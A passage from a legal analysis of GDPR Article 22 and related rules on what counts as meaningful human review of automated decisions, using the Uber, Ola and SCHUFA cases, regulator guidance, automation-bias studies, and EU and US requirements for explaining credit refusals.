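| Ola's fraud scores | Not the main issue; the parties disputed the effects | No significant effect shown | Automated decision |
| Ola's fare deductions | None in the court's reported reasoning | Automated decision | Not among the processes that Biber lists |
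| Ride allocation at Uber and Ola | Not the main issue; the parties disputed the effects | No significant effect shown | Automated decision |

The guideline criteria are hard to apply to ride allocation. An app has seconds to match a passenger with a driver, which is too little time for a person to weigh the relevant data. Engineers and managers choose the rules the software follows, but Article 22 concerns individual decisions, and they take no part in individual matches. If a match is a decision under Article 22, a company can't realistically avoid the article's restrictions by adding reviewers. It needs a ground under Article 22(2), such as necessity for its contract with the driver.

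### What the appeal gave the drivers

The Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola to disclose the factors their systems used and the relative weight of those factors at an aggregate level. The information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. Both companies argued that disclosure would harm their trade secrets, but the judges said they could protect those secrets without withholding everything. Uber did not fully comply, and a court later ordered it to pay penalties, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

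The judges also held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to learn the logic behind a decision only when it falls within Article 22. They accepted that the Dutch text, read literally, could also cover partly automated decisions, but preferred the narrower sense they found in the English and French versions. Metikoš disagrees, arguing that the words "at least in those cases" allow the broader reading in English and French too. He points out that in 2020 Austria's data protection authority granted a request for the logic behind a decision that was not fully automated. He would have preferred the Austrian view, because an algorithm can be crucial even when a person takes the final decision.

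On the narrow reading, if Uber had proved that its team properly reviewed the dismissals, the three drivers who won their case would have had no right to learn how the software picked them out. Proper review might have led to better decisions while leaving the drivers with less information about how those decisions were made.

### Reviewers who nearly always agree

The SCHUFA ruling came eight months after the Amsterdam appeals and complicates the position of companies that employ human reviewers. If a fraud score is itself a decision whenever someone "draws strongly" on it, a careful review afterwards might not take the case outside Article 22. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has already applied the SCHUFA test to an organisation that both computed the result and used it.

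The two tests will often lead to the same result. If reviewers weigh the driver's explanation and record alongside the score, the score probably doesn't determine the outcome. The results may differ when diligent reviewers still nearly always agree with the software. If a team spends an hour on each of 1,000 flagged drivers and confirms 980 of the flags, this looks like real involvement under the guidelines, but a court applying SCHUFA might conclude that the score leads to dismissal in almost all cases.

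A high rate of agreement between reviewers and software doesn't show whether the review is meaningful, because accurate software and lazy reviewers can both produce one. A company could test its reviewers by adding 50 files of drivers it knows to be honest to the queue, marked as suspicious. Clearing 45 of them would show that the team is exercising judgment, while clearing only two would show that it isn't. The results would be better evidence of human judgment than the location of the team's office, though no Amsterdam judge asked for such a test.

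### The fine against Uber

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber for making solely automated decisions about drivers and giving them too little information. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, it would be the second-largest GDPR fine, after the €1.2 billion Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

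The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority, through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers when it suspected fraud or when their customer ratings were too low. It permanently deactivated drivers whose ratings stayed low.

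PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of roughly €44.5 billion. The maximum is 4%, or about €1.78 billion, so Uber's fine was a little under half of that.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate and that its policies included human reviews and let drivers dispute suspensions. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also denied that it had ever automated permanent deactivations, and said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports a slightly different statement, that Uber no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated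 systems alone, which is hard to reconcile with its denial that it ever did so.

### Does the fine test the penumbra?

The decision gives other companies little guidance on what "solely" means. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in the process, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), so Uber's deactivations clearly fell within the term. The authority did not have to compare a quick review with a thorough one or ask what reviewers knew. A company whose employees spend 20 seconds on each file learns only that a process with no human review can cost €825 million. It was already clear that Article 22 covered such a process.

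If Uber produces evidence on appeal that people took part in the permanent deactivations, the judges will have to decide whether their involvement was meaningful, and they may have to say more about the standard than the authority did.

The decision does matter for another open phrase, "similarly significantly". In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court had held that a temporary block before an investigation did not affect a driver significantly, even though software imposed it, because the block had no lasting effect. According to the CNIL, the Dutch authority took the opposite view because drivers with blocked accounts can no longer take rides or earn money through the app.

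The authority's view fits better with what happens to drivers. Suppose Uber's software blocks two drivers on a Friday evening. An employee clears one of them within an hour and the other on Monday, after he has lost a weekend's fares. Both blocks were temporary, but the second may have left the driver unable to pay his rent. If any interruption of earnings is significant, though, the first block also falls under Article 22, even though that driver lost perhaps one or two rides. The published summaries give no minimum length for a block, so an engineer can't tell whether a ten-minute lock while the app checks a driver's identity is allowed.

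The timing of the review also matters. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have looked at these decisions "first". If a suspension is a decision, an employee who examines it the next day provides human intervention after the decision rather than human involvement in it. The reviews and dispute procedures that Uber describes may help drivers, but they would not take a suspension outside Article 22 unless they came before it.

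Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the food delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024. Foodinho used software to score riders and assign them orders, and the authority treated these as automated decisions that affected riders' opportunities to work. Among other violations, it found that Foodinho had not given riders the safeguards in Article 22(3), including a way to obtain human intervention and contest a decision. Like the Uber fine, the Foodinho decisions show more clearly what a company must add to an automated process than how much human work would take the process outside Article 22.

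The table draws on the guidelines, the Amsterdam judgments and the Uber fine. It lists the facts that have counted for or against meaningful human involvement, and who holds the evidence for each.

| Fact | How it has counted | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result | For, in the guidelines | The company |
| The reviewer considers all relevant data and weighs other factors | For, in the guidelines | The company, if it keeps case notes |
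| Two employees investigate and must agree | For, in 2021, when the drivers did not contest it; it did not save Uber in 2023 | The company |
| The notice names the driver's conduct | For, in the fourth driver's case in 2023 | The driver |
| The notice is vague | Against, in 2023 | The driver |
| The company's privacy statement describes the decision as automated | Against, in 2023 | Anyone |
| The company does not show what its reviewers know | Against, in 2023 | The company |
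| Nobody hears the driver, and the team works in another country | Against, in 2023 | The driver for the hearing, the company for the location |
| Nobody takes part before the software blocks the account | Against, in the 2026 fine, now under appeal | The company |

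## Human review defined in advance by legislators and regulators

Drivers had already lost their accounts by the time the Amsterdam judges could decide whether Uber's reviewers had done enough. Legislators and regulators have also tried to describe adequate review in advance, so that companies know what to build. The UK has written "meaningful human involvement" into a statute, California has defined "human involvement" in regulations, and the Dutch data protection authority has published guidance for organisations that use algorithms to decide about people. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) instead requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

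### What depends on each definition

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Parliament adopted the standard of the 2017–18 guidelines but left out their criteria for a competent reviewer. It added only that anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. With Parliament's approval, a minister can make regulations listing cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

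The same section of the Act contains a much clearer definition for the intelligence services. Their decisions are entirely automated if the process gives no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An outsider with access to the software could check in minutes whether that opportunity exists. But if an officer always had the opportunity and never used it, the decisions would still not count as entirely automated.

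Under the Act, most solely automated decisions also no longer need a basis in contract, law or consent. The company must instead tell people about the decision, let them respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The tighter restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Before the bill passed, Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that it removed the existing right against solely automated decisions in all other cases. A British company that overestimates its reviewers' role in decisions may therefore owe people safeguards it never offered, while a Dutch company that makes the same mistake may have acted unlawfully by making the decisions.

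The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has supplied the missing criteria only in a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, which it put out for consultation in March 2026. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later that year and a statutory code of practice after it.

California's binding regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* (2025). Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations*. That part gives consumers rights to opt out of automated decisions and to obtain information about them. It applies only where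 technology replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. A business with enough human involvement in its decisions is therefore exempt from these rules, under what the National Law Review calls the "human involvement" exception.

An earlier draft, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" a human decision, for example a score that a reviewer treats as a key factor. This was close to the SCHUFA test, under which a score can be a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The agency dropped the phrase, so a Californian lender can now rely heavily on a score and stay outside the rules, as long as a qualified person does the analysis that the definition requires.

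The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consulted on a draft called *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) and published the final guidance in July 2025, describing it as practical help in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). Several organisations had asked about the document's legal status, according to the authority's *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025). The guidance doesn't bind courts, but the authority used it in August 2025 when it wrote to the Dutch tax service, which had more than 100 tools for selecting tax returns and taxpayers to check. The service had reported human involvement for over three-quarters of these tools. In its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), the authority told the service to establish whether that involvement was meaningful, and cited the guidance on what "meaningful"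 requires.

Article 14 of the AI Act is binding law, although the duties for high-risk systems start on a separate timetable. The article doesn't define when a decision is solely automated. An employer whose recruitment tool has an excellent override function, as Article 14 requires, could still breach Article 22 of the GDPR because nobody ever uses that function.

### What the reviewer needs

Every text except the British statute requires the reviewer to be able to change the result. The Dutch guidance goes furthest, because it covers practical obstacles as well as formal powers. In its example, a manager receives an automatic alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the software has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has explained how to correct the system.

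The texts differ more on what a reviewer must look at. The Dutch authority expects reviewers to consider all relevant data, including anything the affected person could add. In one example, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. California also requires reviewers to consider relevant information besides the output. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should consider the relevant data and factors "on which the decision was based". A reviewer could meet that standard by rereading the clocking-in data, which would not show the appointment.

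The ICO distinguishes human involvement in making a decision from human intervention afterwards, and sets stricter requirements for intervention. In *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), it tells companies that a person who reconsiders a decision must also weigh any new evidence from the individual. The Dutch authority uses "meaningful human intervention" for both stages.

| Text | Knowledge | Information | Time | Authority | Record of disagreement |
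|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Act, Article 22A | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| ICO draft | Training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | The relevant data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision takes effect; no minimum per case | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | A record of how the person took part |
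| California | How to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Not specified | Authority to make or change the decision | None in the definition |
| Dutch guidance | The skills to make the decision and a general grasp of the algorithm | All relevant data, including what the affected person can add | Enough for the type of decision; no fixed unit | Freedom to overrule the output without fear of punishment | Monitoring of how often reviewers reject the output |
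| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's capacities and limits, and the tendency to over-rely on it | Output that the overseer can interpret | Not specified | Ability to disregard, override or reverse the output, or stop the system | None in Article 14 |

The most detailed list comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload for each shift, a log of every override and a second, independent reviewer for decisions with legal effects. It is a voluntary self-assessment, and even this list doesn't specify a number of cases or minutes for review.

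### Four hundred flags a day

Suppose a delivery platform's software flags 400 couriers' accounts a day for suspected fraud. Two reviewers work eight hours each, which gives them 2.4 minutes per account if they take no breaks. They clear two couriers a day and confirm the other 398 suspensions. Both reviewers are trained, can clear any courier, and see the courier's GPS trace and order history as well as the fraud score. They finish each review before the suspension takes effect. They have no time to phone anybody, and the system records their verdicts but not their reasons.

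The arrangement probably passes California's test. The reviewers understand the score, compare it with other information and have the authority to reject it. A lawyer could argue that nobody can "analyze" a file in 2.4 minutes, but the definition sets no minimum review time. If the platform removed the GPS trace and order history to speed up review, leaving only the score, the arrangement would fail.

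The software also satisfies Article 14, so far as the article applies, because it allows overseers to understand and override it. The platform, not the software's maker, is responsible for the number of staff. Article 26 of the AI Act requires an organisation using a high-risk system to give its overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Whether "support" includes a third colleague is unsettled.

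The platform does well on most points in the ICO's draft. Its reviewers check every case, as the ICO does not accept spot checks, and they do so in time to change the outcome. However, the log shows only what they decided, and the ICO expects a record of how they were involved. The platform could fix that with a short notes field. It is harder to judge whether the review has the "actual impact on the outcome" that the draft calls for. It plainly had one for the two couriers who kept their accounts, but the draft doesn't explain whether a review that confirms nearly every decision has an impact on the other cases.

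The platform's review is most likely to fail under the Dutch guidance. The consultation text warns that daily targets can undermine a review, and each of these reviewers has in effect a daily target of 200. The letter to the tax service adds that an assessment may lack sufficient meaning if the employee can't take individual circumstances into account, and that time pressure can make a decision count as solely automated. Both warnings fit the platform, but they describe only what "may" or "can" happen, and the authority states that there is no ideal unit of time. An average of 2.4 minutes per flag might be enough if most flags concern couriers who marked meals as delivered while ten kilometres away.

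The British statute gives no answer at all. A court would have to supply one, or a minister could do so by regulation.

The EDPS checklist shows how a requirement can be ineffective if it doesn't specify a number. The platform could set a maximum of 200 cases per shift and tick the box for a workload quota. If it added a second independent reviewer for every case without hiring anyone, the time for each review would fall to 1.2 minutes.

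A legal minimum review time would be easy to check but costly. At ten minutes a case, the platform would need 4,000 minutes a day, which means nine reviewers instead of two, and they would waste much of that time on simple flags. The Dutch consultation text makes a better suggestion, that an organisation should test how long reviewers need before it starts using an algorithm. If the platform's trial showed that a proper check took six minutes and its rota allowed 2.4, a judge or an engineer could draw the same conclusion from those figures. However, the guidance presents this as good practice and doesn't make the comparison decisive.

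### What two overturned flags can mean

The two daily reversals, and the 0.5% overturn rate, could come from either of two very different platforms. On the first, the software wrongly flags two couriers a day and the reviewers catch both mistakes. On the second, it wrongly flags 40 a day and the reviewers catch two, so 38 honest couriers lose their accounts.

The overturn rate is the share of flags that are wrong multiplied by the share of wrong flags that reviewers catch, assuming that reviewers never clear a courier who did commit fraud. Neither share can be calculated from the overturn rate alone. Both platforms have a rate of 0.5%, but on the first, 0.5% of flags are wrong and reviewers catch all of them, while on the second, 10% are wrong and reviewers catch 5% of those.

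In *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, Hennis (2026) suggests that reviewers should depart from the system's proposals often enough to prove that they can. This test would penalise the first platform for having accurate software, and a manager could easily game it by telling staff to overturn one flag in 20. High override rates are also a warning sign, since the EDPS considers a system unfit for use if it needs frequent human correction, and the ICO treats regular reversals after complaints as a possible sign of a faulty system.

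In 2019, the ICO warned that decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). Asking for evidence of assessment is sensible, but reviewers can write reasons as routinely as they click to approve, so written reasons don't necessarily show genuine assessment.

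A platform can measure *d*, the share of mistakes its reviewers catch, by planting files of honest couriers in the review queue, as Uber could have done with drivers. If the reviewers clear 18 of 20 such files, they catch about 90% of mistakes, and two reversals a day imply only two or three wrong flags a day, compared with about 40 if they clear just one file. Twenty files give only a rough estimate, since a score of 18 could reflect a true rate from about 68% to 99%, so the platform would have to repeat the test. The planted mistakes must also be as hard to spot as real ones. The Dutch authority calls this method "mystery shopping", and the EDPS includes it in its checklist.

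A blind second review estimates *e* instead. Experienced investigators receive 100 flagged files and 100 unflagged ones, without the score or the first reviewer's verdict, and take as long as they need. The unflagged files keep them from assuming that the software suspected everyone. If they clear ten flagged couriers whom the first reviewers did not, the low overturn rate came from poor review. This test is slower and can miss errors that everyone shares. For example, if a courier's phone lost its signal and no file records it, the second investigator may be as wrong as the first.

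Recording disagreements can discourage them. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into categories, which advisers could formally override but rarely did. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* attributes their difficulty in overriding it to heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from the organisation. The Dutch consultation text adds that the system recorded every correction, and that a trainer had warned staff not to make any because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Employees have a reason to agree with the algorithm if only their disagreements are visible, so a company would do better to sample and question confirmations as well.

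### Whether people catch the machine's mistakes

People tend to trust automated output too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, and they often miss errors they could have found unaided. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The researchers made 12 of the suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at each level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% in the least experienced group and 46% in the most experienced.

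Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors given error-free advice. Every definition that mentions knowledge relies partly on training, but these doctors had more of it than most fraud reviewers are likely to get.

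Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied hiring, which is closer to the decisions that data protection law usually covers. Their 528 participants chose between job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. With no AI, or with a neutral one, they picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates in up to 90% of cases. Some were influenced even by recommendations they thought were poor.

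Advice can also change how much weight people give to a known risk. Green and Chen (2021) ran an online experiment in which 2,140 people made simulated decisions about bail and government loans. Seeing an algorithm's risk score made participants more cautious about loans, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. A score can therefore shift a reviewer's judgment even when it contains no mistake.

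In three Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants in all, however, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than identical advice from a human expert. The last experiment used civil servants, shortly after a scandal over an algorithm in the childcare benefits system, which may have made them wary. The finding suggests that people may defer to advice whether it comes from a machine or a person. A reviewer who defers equally to software and to colleagues will still confirm a wrong flag against a courier.

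None of these participants handled 200 files a day for months. The experiments also included far more errors than most working systems would make, and rare errors are easier to miss. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for target objects, they missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. If the platform's software is wrong only once in 200 flags, its reviewers have a harder task than the participants did.

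### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assumed people could supervise algorithms effectively, although research suggested that they mostly could not. He argued that the requirement gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty tool because an official will check its output, and when the tool does damage, the agency and its supplier can blame the official. The Dutch guidance reports a similar point from a 2024 event, where Green and Ben Wagner, another researcher, discussed human review as a "band-aid" on a process that is already broken.

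Green wants institutions to carry the burden instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review both, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

His objection is strongest where human review removes other duties. The second delivery platform, which wrongly suspends 38 couriers a day, could claim California's exception and owe none of them an opt-out or an explanation under those rules. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*, many British employers told the ICO that their recruitment tools merely supported human decisions, but the regulator's evidence suggested that often nobody was meaningfully involved. In evidence reproduced on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee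 used "quasi-automation" for processes in which someone looks at a case for three to five seconds so that the organisation can say a human decided. The objection is weaker against the AI Act, because Article 14 applies in addition to separate duties on data quality, accuracy and risk management, and good oversight does not excuse a maker from any of them.

Regulators have accepted part of the criticism. The EDPS warns that human oversight is no "silver bullet" and cannot make up for a badly designed system. The Dutch authority tells organisations to consider whether the decision is ethical in the first place, and not to push responsibility for the whole process onto the reviewer. But both regulators' guidance is advisory, so ignoring these warnings does not in itself break any rule.

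Another reply is that reviewers do more than catch statistical errors. The Dutch guidance draws on work by the researcher Reuben Binns to argue that algorithms reflect general patterns, while people can attend to the circumstances of one case. The record of the warehouse worker's lateness was accurate and the software applied its rule correctly, but only someone who knew about the dentist could see that the result was unfair. An experiment that counts missed errors doesn't measure this benefit. The benefit is a good reason to keep people involved, but reviewers need time and information to learn about such circumstances, and the two reviewers at the delivery platform have neither.

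The Polish case can support either side. The advisers' trouble came from workloads, training and fear of blame, all of which an employer can change, so it doesn't prove that oversight must fail. But the Pakistani doctors had training and no ministry watching them, and planted errors still lowered their scores. Green argues only that nobody should rely on oversight without first checking that it works. Under his proposal, the delivery platform would have to show before launch that its reviewers catch wrong flags, which California's definition would not require.

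## What an explanation of an automated decision must contain

If a company's human review is too superficial to count, its decisions can fall within Article 22, and the people affected can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether that phrase entitled people to an explanation of their own result. *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) argued that it did not. The GDPR gives this view some support, because it mentions an explanation only in a recital. *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) took a functional approach, in which information is meaningful if it helps people use their rights. Advocate General Richard de la Tour cited the paper for that approach in his 2024 opinion for the Court of Justice of the European Union in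 CK's case. In February 2025 the court agreed with him that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it produced.

### What the agency told CK

The agency had given CK a score that showed very good credit standing and told her that it applied "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. In 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that she could not tell from this how the agency had predicted her behaviour.

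The expert whom the Vienna court later appointed listed the minimum that the agency had to disclose. CK should receive the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check the answer, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. According to the Advocate General, the expert asked for at least 25 comparable cases. The Vienna judges feared that without such a check any company could send false information, which would make the right useless.

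### What the Court of Justice required

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce a result such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and it must let her understand which of her personal data the agency used. The complexity of the agency's system does not excuse it from giving this explanation.

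The word "actually" matters in that ruling because the good score CK received is very unlikely to have led to the refusal. If the agency had made a different profile for the phone company, CK could obtain it under her ordinary right of access to her data. The agency would also have to explain how it produced that profile and why it differed from the one it had sent her.

The Court ruled that a company cannot explain a decision by merely sending a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. The expert had thought that CK needed the formula to understand her profile, but on the Court's reasoning she might not understand it even with the formula.

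The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could instead find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, such as "you would have got the contract if you had had no unpaid bills".

The Advocate General thought that a company should disclose the weighting of its criteria as well as the criteria themselves, and that the information should be complete enough for the person to verify that the method really led to the result. The Court's answer contains neither requirement. It treated checking the accuracy of personal data as part of the ordinary right of access, but gave CK no means to check that the explanation was true. This is a serious gap. CK had reason to be suspicious only because her score was so plainly too good for a refusal, and a mediocre score with a plausible explanation might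 have satisfied her.

A regulator or court can sometimes check the information on the affected person's behalf. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot fix the outcome in advance, so the Court rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A credit agency can therefore no longer end a dispute over access by claiming secrecy. This also bears on the SCHUFA cases that Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent back to the court in Dresden.

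### Four ways to explain a refusal

Suppose a credit agency scores phone customers out of 100, and a phone company refuses anyone who scores below 60. Eva applies and scores 47.

| Factor | Points available | Eva's data | Eva's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time at current address | 4 a year, up to 20 | 1 year | 4 |
| Time with current bank | 2 a year, up to 20 | 3 years | 6 |
| Monthly income | 1 per €100, up to 30 | €2,200 | 22 |
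| Missed payments in the past two years | 30 for none, 15 for one, 0 for more | One | 15 |
| Total | 100 | | 47 |

The agency could send Eva the formula, *S = 4a + 2b + i + p*, where *a* is her years at the address, *b* her years with the bank, *i* her income in hundreds of euros and *p* her points for payment history. She couldn't understand it without a key. If the agency explained the letters and limits and added her own figures, 4 + 6 + 22 + 15 = 47, she could check the sum herself. A court could reasonably accept that explanation, because the Court objected to complex formulas and this one is simple. The Advocate General also thought companies were free to disclose technical details as long as they explained them. A formula with 300 terms would be too complex, even with a key.

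A list of inputs would be easier to read, but it would leave out the procedure and principles that the ruling requires. It might say, "We considered your address history, your bank account, your income and your payment record." Eva would then know which data the agency used, and one paragraph of the English text of the judgment, taken alone, seems to require little more. But according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must also understand "how they have been used". The list is also close to what CK received. Adding that the agency gave the data "equal weighting" would not help much, because Eva still could not tell whether her income had counted for or against her.

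The agency could instead rank its reasons: "The main reason was your short time at your current address. The second was a missed payment." Eva would then know what to dispute, but not that she was 13 points short or that the two reasons lowered her score by almost the same amount, 16 points and 15. A court might accept this explanation as a statement of the principles applied, but one that followed the Advocate General would want the weights too.

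A counterfactual would fit the Court's suggestion most closely, such as "With no missed payment, you would have scored 62 and got the contract." This would help Eva if the missed payment is a mistake in the agency's records. But the agency could just as truthfully write, "With ten years at your bank, you would have scored 61 and got the contract." If Eva received only that sentence, she wouldn't learn that the agency had recorded a missed payment, so she couldn't dispute it. A single counterfactual chosen by the company could therefore match the Court's suggestion and still defeat the main purpose of the information, which is to help people contest the decision.

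Listing every change that would have been enough by itself solves most of this problem. Eva would have passed if she had missed no payments, lived at her address for five years or been with her bank for ten. A higher income alone would not have been enough, because it could have added at most eight points.

The safest letter would combine the approaches: "You scored 47 and needed 60. You got 4 of 20 points for time at your address, 6 of 20 for time with your bank, 22 of 30 for income and 15 of 30 for payment history, because of one missed payment. Without it, you would have passed." An engineer could generate such a letter automatically for any similar scorecard, and it would meet even the Advocate General's demand for weights. The agency might object that the letter reveals most of the formula, and a court or regulator would then have to weigh that objection.

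If the agency doesn't know the phone company's pass mark, it could tell Eva that a clean record would have raised her score to 62, but not whether she would have got the contract. The Court gives a credit profile as an example of a result, which suggests that explaining the change in the score might be enough. Eva would then have to ask the phone company for the pass mark.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

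American lenders have long had to provide something like a ranked list of reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require a lender to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons for the refusal or explain how to obtain them. The lender can't just cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

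The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes the official interpretation of these rules. Its *Comment for 1002.9* says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if an applicant may not see how a factor such as "age of automobile" relates to repaying a loan. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The rules set no number of reasons, but the bureau thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

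A notice to Eva that listed only "length of residence" and "missed payments" could be enough in the United States. In the EU it probably wouldn't be, because it doesn't explain how the agency used those facts. But the American duty covers more decisions. It applies whether software or a person refuses the loan, whereas a European lender may avoid the duty to explain by proving meaningful human involvement. In the United States, if an applicant is refused because of her score, the reasons must come from the score. If she passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed.

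The American rules are also more precise about how to choose the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or among all applicants. It then reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average. The averages in this table are invented, like Eva's scorecard.

| Factor | Eva's points | Average of those who just passed | Eva's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Eva's shortfall |
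|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at address | 4 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Time with bank | 6 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Income | 22 | 16 | None | 20 | None |
| Missed payments | 15 | 23 | 8 | 26 | 11 |

A lender that gives two reasons would report the applicant's address and missed payment under the first method, but her missed payment and bank history under the second. Both notices would comply, and neither ranking is more correct, because how far she falls short on each factor depends on the group she is compared with. In this case the lender could avoid the difference by giving three reasons, since the same three factors count against her under both methods.

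The CFPB also issued two circulars about algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) states that lenders may not use algorithms so complex that they cannot give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions, and that failing to understand their own methods is no defence. The second circular, released in September 2023 and published in the Federal Register the following year (CFPB, 2024), gives examples of reasons that are too vague. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. The same is probably true of "purchasing history" if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of the type of shop he used.

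The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew pending review, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final. The duty to give reasons does not depend on the circulars, which were policy statements and created no legal requirements. Regulation B has changed since, but the three principal changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concern discrimination, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes rather than the duty to give reasons.

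Lenders therefore no longer have the bureau's examples or its clear warning about opaque models. A lender might now argue that "insufficient projected income" fairly describes a refusal based on profession, but it would still have to reconcile that argument with the official interpretation, which requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored.

### When explanation methods disagree

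A points-based scorecard is easy to explain because the points add up. Many machine-learning models combine facts in more complicated ways, so engineers use separate methods to estimate how much each fact affected the result. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did. The Court of Justice in effect made faithfulness a legal requirement when it required an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied".

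Suppose the agency replaces Eva's scorecard with a machine-learning model that also gives her 47. A typical applicant scores 70, and three facts distinguish Eva from that applicant: a missed payment, a recent move and a short time with her bank. The engineers run the model on invented applicants who share some of these facts with her.

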